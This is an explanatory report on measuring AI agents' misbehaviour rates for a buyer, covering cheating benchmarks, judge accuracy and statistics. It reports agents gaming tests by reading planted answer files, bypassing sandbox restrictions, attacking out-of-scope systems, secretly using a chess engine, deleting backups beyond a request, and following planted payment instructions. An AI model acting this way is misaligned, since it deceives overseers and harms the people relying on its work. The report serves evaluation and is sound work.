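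The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best scores, but the developer is a poor predictor of a particular model's score. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

Gray Swan's overview page doesn't give the number of runs behind each percentage or name the scaffold. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants, which would mean more than 125 runs per model. One variant per scenario would make exactly 125, and 125 complete runs could not produce the 4.1% for Opus 5.5, since five cheating runs would be 4.0% and six would be 4.8%. A buyer would need the exact number and the scaffold from Gray Swan before relying on a small difference.

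The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above it, but that figure is uncertain too, so a buyer shouldn't rely much on which of the two ranks lower. Both differ from Grok 4.7 by far more than this uncertainty.

A low average can hide a serious weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8% across 25 scenarios, but it might have cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. A company whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20%. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can look for the ones closest to its own work.

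### Cheating on hacking tasks

UK AISI's July 2026 study tested five models on hacking tasks. Each model had to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters, in a simulated computer system. The rules limited how it could do so, and nobody prompted it to cheat. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to go outside the task's scope or took a prohibited action to get a shortcut.

All five did so in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

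- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 runs and Mythos Preview in about 37. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is only about six runs.

An automated judge labeled the runs. UK AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. Because the judge may have missed some cases, UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and it suspects that training methods have a large influence on the rate.

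The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models cheated mostly by attacking systems other than their target or searching the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's cheated mostly by bypassing the restrictions of their test environment. The environment may therefore have affected how the models ranked. Without internet access, OpenAI's models would have lost one of their main ways to cheat, and their rates might have fallen closer to Anthropic's.

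Other audits of cheating on hacking tasks have produced very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The paper's own audit covered 22 models and 23 tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of successful runs.

Part of this spread comes from the denominator. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. That is much closer to UK AISI's figures than 37.1%, which is the share of passing runs that cheated, although UK AISI also counted cheating attempts that failed. But 15.4% is still about 50 times NIST's 0.3%, possibly because the audits covered different models or used different methods to find cheating.

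### Wrong charges and refunds

Princeton's tests include work that is more like paying invoices. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, has access to a database, and can change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds.

An AI judge checked each conversation against four rules. The agent had to avoid unauthorized changes, charge or refund the correct amount, verify the customer's identity and resist attempts to talk it out of the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. High-severity violations were rare among the leading models.

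The original benchmark had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answers in the grading key. Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26 and ran each one five times, for 130 ordinary runs per model. Nearly every agent's safety score was better on these 26 tasks than on all 50, so some of the apparent misbehavior on the full set was probably due to errors in the tasks. Similarly, if the finance department's test records listed the wrong account for a supplier, the department would blame the agent for paying the right one.

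Princeton's leaderboard now covers 15 agents. Its compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. The median score is 0.94, which means that agent broke a rule on about 6% of tasks. The rate was about 1% for the best agent and about 33% for the worst. Agents that complete more tasks don't always break fewer rules. One that completed 79.0% of tasks broke rules about twice as often as one that completed 46.7%.

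These percentages cover violations of all the rules, and the leaderboard has no separate figure for wrong charges and refunds, the violations a finance department would most like to know about. The percentages also appear to average the airline tasks with the GAIA tasks. The leaderboard's harm score, which is 1 minus the average severity of an agent's violations, suggests this. Even a low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, so an agent with any violations on a benchmark can score at most 0.75 there. Yet one agent has a harm score of 0.88, which is consistent with averaging 0.75 on one benchmark and 1 on the other. If the percentages are averaged the same way, an agent with 1% violations overall might have 2% on the airline tasks and none on GAIA.

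### Which vendor comparisons survive a change of test

The tests differ in almost everything that determines a rate.

| Test | Event counted | Tasks | Runs per model | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating | 25 scenarios of ordinary work | Probably more than 125 | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| UK AISI | Attempted cheating | Hacking tasks | 475 | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Princeton | Breaking a preset rule | Airline customer service and general assistance | Five per task | About 1% to 33% |

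Percentages from different rows can't be compared. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 9.1%, but Gray Swan and UK AISI gave them different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic halved its models' cheating. A buyer can at most check whether models rank in the same order on different tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic rank differently from test to test. In UK AISI's July study, both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models. In the hacking challenge behind UK AISI's incident later that month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also leads Gray Swan's table. The tests covered different Anthropic models, so differences between the models, as well as between the tasks, may explain the change in ranking. A buyer who concluded from the July study that Anthropic's agents overstep less would have been wrong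 about Mythos 5.

Models can also rank differently within a single tracker depending on which event it counts. Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, Faisal reports, but they trail the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating. Princeton's researchers similarly found that an agent's reliability scores varied substantially between their two benchmarks.

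Some comparisons are better supported. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol did better than Gemini 4 Neon, on cheating and on two tests of how well a model resists requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, attackers succeeded in 1.4% of single attempts against Astra, 2.3% against Sol and 5.7% against Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. This support is limited because Gray Swan ran all these tests and the weapons tests concern misuse by people.

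Very large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to persist under a different scaffold. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most in Gray Swan's test, and it also dropped in Lia and Dipta's ranking once their tasks contained hazards. That ranking measures task success, so it doesn't confirm the 62.8% cheating rate, but it is consistent with it. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash for strong evidence that its scaffold prevents cheating.

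The finance department's choice between two good models could depend on the kind of misbehavior it expects. If A had built its agent on GPT-6.2 Astra and B had used Gemini 4 Neon, the cheating results would favor A, but the prompt-injection results might favor B. The department would learn more by testing both agents on two kinds of invoices, over-limit ones that an agent could split and ones that contain hidden instructions, then weighting the results by how often it receives each kind.

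## Estimating a low rate from limited runs and imperfect judges

Suppose the finance department wants to check vendor A's claim of 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices. If it uses an automated judge to label the runs, the judge will mislabel some of them, and these errors can easily outnumber the unauthorized payments. Even with a perfect judge, a few thousand runs might contain no unauthorized payments.

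### When most flags are false

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of runs with misbehavior that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and an agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs contain misbehavior, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 runs are clean, and the judge flags 1% of them, or 999.

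The judge flags 1,089 runs in total, so the observed rate is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate. About 92% of the flags are false.

The same arithmetic works for any judge:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that uncorrected results overstate low rates and understate high ones. For the judge above, the switch from overstating to understating happens at a true rate of about 9%.

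The correction works only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. To measure it, people label some runs by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. Suppose the judge flagged 10 of the 1,000 runs they found to be clean. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that count, runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The corrected rate is below zero at 98.2% and about 0.7% at 99.5%, so the department would know only that the agent's misbehavior rate is somewhere between zero and 0.7%, which is seven times the true rate.

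Running the agent more times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the hand-labeled set. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a tester would need about 190,000 hand-labeled clean runs to estimate a rate of 0.1% plus or minus 0.05 percentage points, even if they knew the judge's sensitivity exactly.

Having people read the flagged runs takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 runs, confirm 90 incidents and divide by the judge's 90% sensitivity to estimate a total of 100. CAISI, the AI testing center within NIST, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its AI tool found in old test logs. It warns that the tool may have missed others.

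Estimating how many incidents the judge misses is harder. The judge in the example leaves 98,911 runs unflagged, of which 10 contain misbehavior, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The department could instead add 200 known unauthorized payments to copies of its logs and count how many the judge flags. However, this test measures the judge's sensitivity only to the kinds of unauthorized payment the department thought to add.

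Judge error also hides differences between vendors. If A's agent makes 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices and B's makes 5, a judge with 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity will flag about 102 of A's invoices and 104 of B's. The judge flags B's agent only 3% more often, even though it makes unauthorized payments two and a half times as often.

A judge may also be more accurate on one vendor's runs than on another's. Suppose its specificity is 99% on A's logs and 99.5% on B's, perhaps because B's agent keeps clearer records. It then flags 102 of A's invoices per 10,000 and 54 of B's. If the department corrects both figures using 99%, it estimates a rate of 2 per 10,000 for A and a rate below zero for B, even though B's agent misbehaves more often.

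*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data, with AI judges grading two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same correction for both models could produce a confident result that favored the wrong one. The department should therefore check the judge separately on each vendor's runs.

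### How testers have checked their judges

One of the more detailed checks of AI judges used EvilGenie, the set of programming problems on which Gabor and colleagues made cheating easy. They compared several judges with human reviewers on 308 runs, 12 of which contained cheating. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296, for a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99%. With only 12 cases of cheating, though, the share that GPT-5 misses could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, missed 6 of the 12.

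Four of GPT-5's five known errors came from nine ambiguous problems. In these, the test accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem's instructions, so it was debatable whether an agent that wrote in the expected answer had cheated. A finance department with precise payment rules should therefore expect fewer judge errors than one whose clerks would disagree about the same runs.

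The human reviewers read the runs that at least one detection method had flagged and spot-checked some others. If every method missed the misbehavior in a run, the researchers probably counted that run as clean, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 83%.

Gabor and colleagues also tried hidden tests, which the agent can't see. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven involved cheating, three used rules of thumb that didn't fully solve the problem, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some agents also cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a tester who looked for cheating only among successful runs would have missed these cases.

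A judge's accuracy on one test may not carry over to another. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's, which came from more complicated tasks. The share of missed cases was the same, but the false alarm rate was 4.6% in METR's results, compared with 1% in theirs. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. At that rate of cheating, about 70% of the flags from a judge with METR's error rates would be false.

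Testers can avoid false flags by planting the opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in text games, where a program recorded whenever an agent used a planted shortcut. Efroni and two co-authors then applied the method to 89 coding and terminal tasks in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench. They gave each task an extra folder with the reference solution and the grading tests, and a note explaining what the files were for. A program logged every time an agent opened the files.

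| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 20 of 88 (22.7%) | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 0 of 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 15 of 86 (17.4%) | 0 of 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 87 (34.5%) | 14 of 88 (15.9%) | 0 of 88 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 of 89 (44.9%) | 22 of 88 (25.0%) | 4 of 88 (4.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 of 86 (47.7%) | 52 of 87 (59.8%) | 14 of 86 (16.3%) |

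Every flag here is a real file access, so the rates don't need correcting for false alarms. They are lower bounds, though, because they cover only the planted shortcuts.

Even when it is certain that an agent opened a file, it may be unclear whether the agent did anything wrong. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. A buyer might not call that cheating, but it counts the same as copying the solution and hiding it. After being told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it might still be allowed to run the files.

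Even with an accurate detector, a rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. When Efroni and co-authors ran four of the models on EvilGenie, the models cheated in at most 2% of samples. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass only by cheating, the same four cheated 78% to 100% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on ImpossibleBench.

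For fraud and data leakage, the test closest to the invoice agent's work is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), run by a group of government AI institutes. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for a harmful act, such as making a fake identity. Others were harmless but contained a planted instruction to send money to a third party, or left out information the agent needed to act safely. Two AI judges and human annotators labeled each run pass or fail.

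The judges did much worse than on EvilGenie. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human label on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Some judges passed the agent because it hadn't finished the task, but the annotators failed it because it had started.

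Human annotators also sometimes disagreed about the same run, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Failure rates averaged 54% for one agent and 77% for the other, but these are not rates of harmful behavior, because a fail could also mean that the agent had refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools.

A disagreement rate is also a poor measure of how well a judge handles rare events, because it combines missed cases with false alarms. If an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99.9% of the time. The department needs a separate rate for each kind of error.

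Figures that look like sensitivity and specificity may measure something else. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that rewords harmless instructions until an agent does something harmful. Researchers confirmed 79.5% of the flagged runs they checked and found nothing wrong in 98% of 50 unflagged runs. The paper calls these percentages true positive and true negative rates, but they measure how often a flag or a pass was right. That depends on how common harm is, so the department can't put them into the correction formula. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 99% of flags are right if half of all runs contain misbehavior, but only 8% are right if 0.1% of runs do.

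### What a clean test rules out

Now suppose that the judge is perfect and the agent completes every test run without misbehaving. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

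p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean invoices, the department can say only that the rate is probably below 3 in 500, or 60 per 10,000, which is 30 times A's claimed rate. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the department would need about 30,000 clean runs. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench cost about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, or $1.12 each. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $34,000, which a large vendor could afford but a single buyer might not want to spend on each product.

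The same rule makes the zeros in the table above less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0 incidents in 88 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 3.4%, or 340 per 10,000.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks instead how often a flawed model would pass. The table gives the chance of a completely clean result for three true rates. The first column uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second uses the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

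| True rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that clean tests are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. In a test of 520 runs, a model that misbehaves once in 100 runs will almost certainly fail, while one that misbehaves once in 10,000 will almost certainly pass. Testers can plan for this. The design of *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often agents cause damage, calls for a few hundred runs of each combination tested to support a claim that the incident rate is below 1%.

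A reported rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a developer's reported 0% may not mean zero events if the developer doesn't give the denominator or say how it rounded. A rate of 40 per 10,000, for example, is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

Very small tests can mislead in the same way. To show that AutoElicit's rewording caused the harm, Jones and colleagues first ran each original task five times and kept only those with no harm in any run. But five harmless runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. (The rule of three gives 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few runs.) A task with a 20% chance of harm per run has a 33% chance of passing this filter. AutoElicit then made up to 10 attempts with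 reworded instructions. Even if the rewording had no effect, 10 attempts at such a task would produce harm at least once 89% of the time. Repeated attempts could therefore explain some of AutoElicit's reported success, which reached 72.5% of starting instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 in one group of tasks.

A good agent may fail a test that demands a perfect record. Suppose the department will accept A only if it can show a rate below 5 per 10,000. That takes 6,000 clean invoices, but at A's true rate of 2 per 10,000, the agent has only a 30% chance of processing that many without an unauthorized payment. The department should test more invoices and allow a few unauthorized payments. The upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n after one event in n invoices, 6.3/n after two and 11.8/n after six. With 24,000 invoices, the department could accept up to six unauthorized payments and still show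 a rate below 5 per 10,000, and A's agent would pass about 79% of the time.

### Repeats and new scenarios

The calculations so far assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. An agent that splits one over-limit payment will probably split it again on the next attempt. The usual correction divides the number of runs by a design effect:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

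where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, repeats are as informative as new scenarios. If ρ is 1, every repeat has the same outcome as the first run and adds nothing.

A test with 25 scenarios, five runs of each and a within-scenario correlation of 0.5 has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so its 125 runs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. If all 125 are clean, the upper bound on the incident rate is roughly 7%, compared with 2.4% for 125 independent runs. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modeling the clusters statistically for the final figure.

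Repeating the same scenarios more often would hardly help. Running each of the 25 scenarios 100 times would take 2,500 runs and raise the effective number of runs only from 42 to about 50. Running 125 different scenarios once each would take as many runs as the original test and give 125 effective runs. But writing a new scenario takes much more work than repeating an old one, which is probably why testers repeat so often.

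Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can understate uncertainty. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The success rate averaged 48% but varied widely between tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the differences between tasks gave 7.3 points. As they added attempts, the first figure kept shrinking toward zero, while the second leveled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

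The right figure depends on the question. If the department cares only about those 20 tasks, enough attempts will measure their average as precisely as it likes. If it wants to know about similar tasks that it hasn't tested, it must allow for the chance that another 20 tasks would have given a different result. Buyers usually want to know about untested tasks, since next month's invoices will differ from the test's.

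The cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise showed a similar limit in practice. Its agents made 10 attempts at each hacking task, and the uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. In the fraud and leakage part, the testers ran each task only once per agent and language, so they could not tell whether an agent that failed a task would always fail it.

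Clustering can be worse when agents remember earlier work. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten word games in a row, with a planted solution file and a memory of earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost certainly cheated again. If A's agent keeps a memory between invoices, the department can't treat 1,000 invoices in one session as 1,000 independent trials. It should start some fresh sessions and compare results between them.

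### Telling two vendors apart

Showing that one agent is safer than another usually takes more runs than showing that a single agent is safe. Two standards determine how many. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and 80% is a common choice. With true rates p₁ and p₂, each vendor's agent needs about

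n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The 7.85 comes from the two standards, and stricter ones would raise it.

| True rates | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |
| 2 and 5 per 10,000 | about 61,000 |

To tell A and B apart, the department would need 61,000 invoices for each agent, which is more than it pays in a month. It would expect only about 12 unauthorized payments from A and 30 from B in those samples. If the runs had a design effect of 3, it would need 183,000 invoices for each agent. If it relied on the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and nobody checked the flags, it would need about 2.2 million for each, because false alarms would obscure the difference between the agents.

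Differences of a few cases in published tests therefore deserve little weight. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 coding tasks by satisfying the tests without fixing the problem, while GPT-5 did so in none. If the two models were equally likely to cheat, all five cases would still come from the same model about one time in 16, so the difference narrowly misses the 5% standard for statistical significance.

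The department can save runs by giving both agents the same invoices and comparing only those on which exactly one agent made an unauthorized payment. The saving depends on how often the agents fail on the same invoices. If A's agent fails only on invoices where B's fails too, about 26,000 invoices are enough. If they fail on different invoices, the department saves almost no runs.

The department can save far more by testing only risky invoices. In the four-scenario test described earlier, 18 of every 10,000 real invoices contained a temptation, and neither agent made unauthorized payments on the rest. A's agent therefore fails on 2 of those 18 (11%) and B's on 5 (28%). The department needs only about 85 risky invoices per agent to tell these rates apart, provided it draws them independently and in the same proportions as in its real work.

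The 85 runs are enough only if the agents are safe on ordinary invoices. Checking that an agent makes fewer than 1 unauthorized payment per 10,000 ordinary invoices takes about 30,000 runs with no unauthorized payments. The department could reasonably test risky invoices itself and ask each vendor for evidence about ordinary ones.

### Pooling related scenarios

The department may also want a separate rate for each scenario, so that it can keep the agent away from the worst ones. Five runs per scenario give very rough estimates, since the only possible results are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Averaging all the scenarios gives a steadier number but hides the differences between them.

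Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each scenario's result toward the average of the group. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper about when to end AI tests early, describes it as more stable than either extreme, particularly when some scenarios have many more runs than others. In a simple version,

estimate = (k + w × group average) / (n + w),

where k is the number of runs with misbehavior, n is the number of runs of that scenario and w is the weight of the group, measured in runs. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the results.

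Suppose the group average is 4% and the agent misbehaved in two of five runs of one scenario. With w = 10, the estimate for that scenario is 16% instead of 40%. For a scenario with no misbehavior in five runs, the estimate is 2.7% instead of 0%. Both estimates are more believable than the raw figures if the scenarios are similar.

The weight depends on how much the scenarios differ, which the correlation ρ also measures. In this model w = 1/ρ − 1, so a weight of 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. At a correlation of 0.5, w is 1, and the two estimates become 34% and 0.7%. Pooling therefore changes the estimates little in a strongly clustered test, where the department most needs more information.

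Pooling tasks can also provide more information from AutoElicit's five-run filter. A single task that passed could have a harm rate of up to 45%. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, 58 of the 66 original tasks passed, whereas only about 22 would have passed if every task had a 20% rate. If all the tasks had the same rate, it would be about 2.5%. Most of the original tasks were probably quite safe, although a few could still have had high rates.

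The main assumption is that, before seeing the results, the tester has no particular reason to expect one scenario to be riskier than another. This assumption can fail, as it did in Roth and colleagues' text games, where GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. Pooling the two kinds of cheating would make the estimate too high for the files and too low for the bug. Likewise, the department should not pool forged invoices with duplicates just because both can lead to unauthorized payments.

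A more elaborate statistical model can pool data both within and between groups. The joint exercise analyzed its hacking results with HiBayES, a tool from UK AISI. Its statistical model grouped tasks under two benchmarks and shared some information between the AI models. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any other factor, which a single average would have hidden. Adding another level of grouping made the fit slightly worse, so more structure isn't always better. This analysis measured how often agents solved hacking tasks, but the same method applies to misbehavior.

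Pooling can also help compare models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which had few questions. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference between two models included zero, although the models did differ. A pooled statistical model reduced the noise from the short task by using prior information about how models perform.

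Prior information can also determine most of the result. Suppose a vendor reports 125 clean, independent runs. With a prior in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the upper bound is about 235 per 10,000. With a prior worth 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3.00 per 10,000 before the test and 2.96 after it, so nearly all of the apparent evidence comes from the prior. Earlier tests of the same agent on similar work could justify such a prior, but the department should ask to see those tests and calculate the bound without them.

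## How much the rate changes with prompt, scaffold and setting

Even a precise rate describes only one deployment. If Vendor A measures 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices, that rate may no longer hold after the vendor adds a line to the agent's instructions or the finance department connects the agent to a log it shares with other agents. In published tests, changes like these have moved the same model's rate by tens of percentage points, so a public table of models is less useful than a test of the two products.

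### Splitting the rate into parts

A simple way to describe the differences between measured rates is

rate = overall average + model + scaffold + prompt + task + interaction + run-to-run variation.

Each term measures how much that part raises or lowers the rate. The model's effect is how far its rate across all scaffolds lies from the overall average, and the scaffold's effect is how far its rate across all models lies from that average. Run-to-run variation is what remains when the same agent repeats the same task. The interaction is how much the rate for a particular model in a particular scaffold differs from the rate expected from their separate effects.

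Suppose vendor A sells model P and vendor B sells model Q, each in its own scaffold, and someone tests both models in both scaffolds. These invented figures show the number of unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices.

| | A's scaffold | B's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Model Q | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

P is safer than Q in A's scaffold but less safe in B's. Perhaps P pays whatever account number it receives, which works well when the scaffold looks up the number but badly when the scaffold copies it from the invoice. Q might detect more wrong account numbers but make more mistakes with amounts.

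P's average is 0.5 above the overall average, and A's scaffold is 2 below it. Adding these effects to the overall average gives an expected rate of 4.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 3 for P in A's scaffold. The measured rate is 2, so the size of the interaction is 1. Each effect's share of the variation is proportional to its square, which gives 5% for the model, 76% for the scaffold and 19% for the interaction. With two models and two scaffolds, the order of the models reverses between scaffolds whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here.

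A public table of both models' rates in a scaffold like B's would show 8 for P and 5 for Q. A department that relied on it would reject A, whose finished product has the lowest rate of the four.

### What a few words in the prompt can do

In an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, also tested the effect of different prompts. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. Kouremetis analyzed 1,495 of the 1,518 runs, excluding a set in which Grok 4.20 mostly did nothing.

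The rates below count every attempt to cheat, successful or not.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Warned of automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.5% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | left out | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
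| Average of all models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of all 22 models when given no instruction and tied for the lowest under the strictest instruction. Grok 4.20's rate hardly changed. A buyer who ranked the models by their rates without an instruction would learn little about how they behave once a company has written down its rules, as most finance departments have.

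The warning did not appear to hurt performance. Models solved 34.4% of the tasks honestly under the strictest prompt, compared with 26.1% without an instruction. But it did not reduce every kind of cheating. The number of runs in which models looked for solutions online fell from 161 without an instruction to 25 under the strictest prompt, while the number in which they searched the test's own systems for the answer rose from 15 to 20.

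There is only weak evidence that telling models not to cheat makes them cheat more. In a blog summary of the study, Kouremetis reported that the instructions had this effect on four models, but the full paper treats such increases as chance. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the paper estimates run-to-run variation from runs without cheating, in which a task's result changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. By that measure, two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 of the 23 tasks. The largest increase was for Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on 7 tasks without an instruction and 16 when told not to. Even that increase isn't significant after correcting for the number of models compared, and the model didn't cheat at all under the strictest prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's increase under a general warning in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench could also be chance, since a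 difference that large would occur about one time in nine if the warning had no effect.

A much smaller change had a large effect in a chess test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" to beat a strong chess program and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition saying that the moves had to come from the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 runs and lost every game.

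Five runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, which is still far below 20 out of 20. Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings and retested the best five. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" led to engine use in 1 of 10 runs, and a definition of just "Your own knowledge" led to it in 3 of 10.

Hoang concludes that the original result was weak evidence of a knowing violation, because a model trained to use tools might count those tools as part of its ability. Brendan Long replied that a tester can try dozens of wordings to find the right one, but a user has to know before asking that the AI will do what they meant. Long's point matters more to a buyer, who still loses the money if an agent pays the wrong account because it misread an instruction. Hoang's result does suggest that defining the terms an agent could misread is an easy remedy.

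Telling an agent what it is allowed to do can matter as much as listing prohibitions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond the request, for example by deleting the only backup of some passwords. The study ran 76 scenarios with and without a passage that spelled out the agent's authority. Removing the passage raised the rate of overreach by 12 to 17 percentage points for all three models tested. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%.

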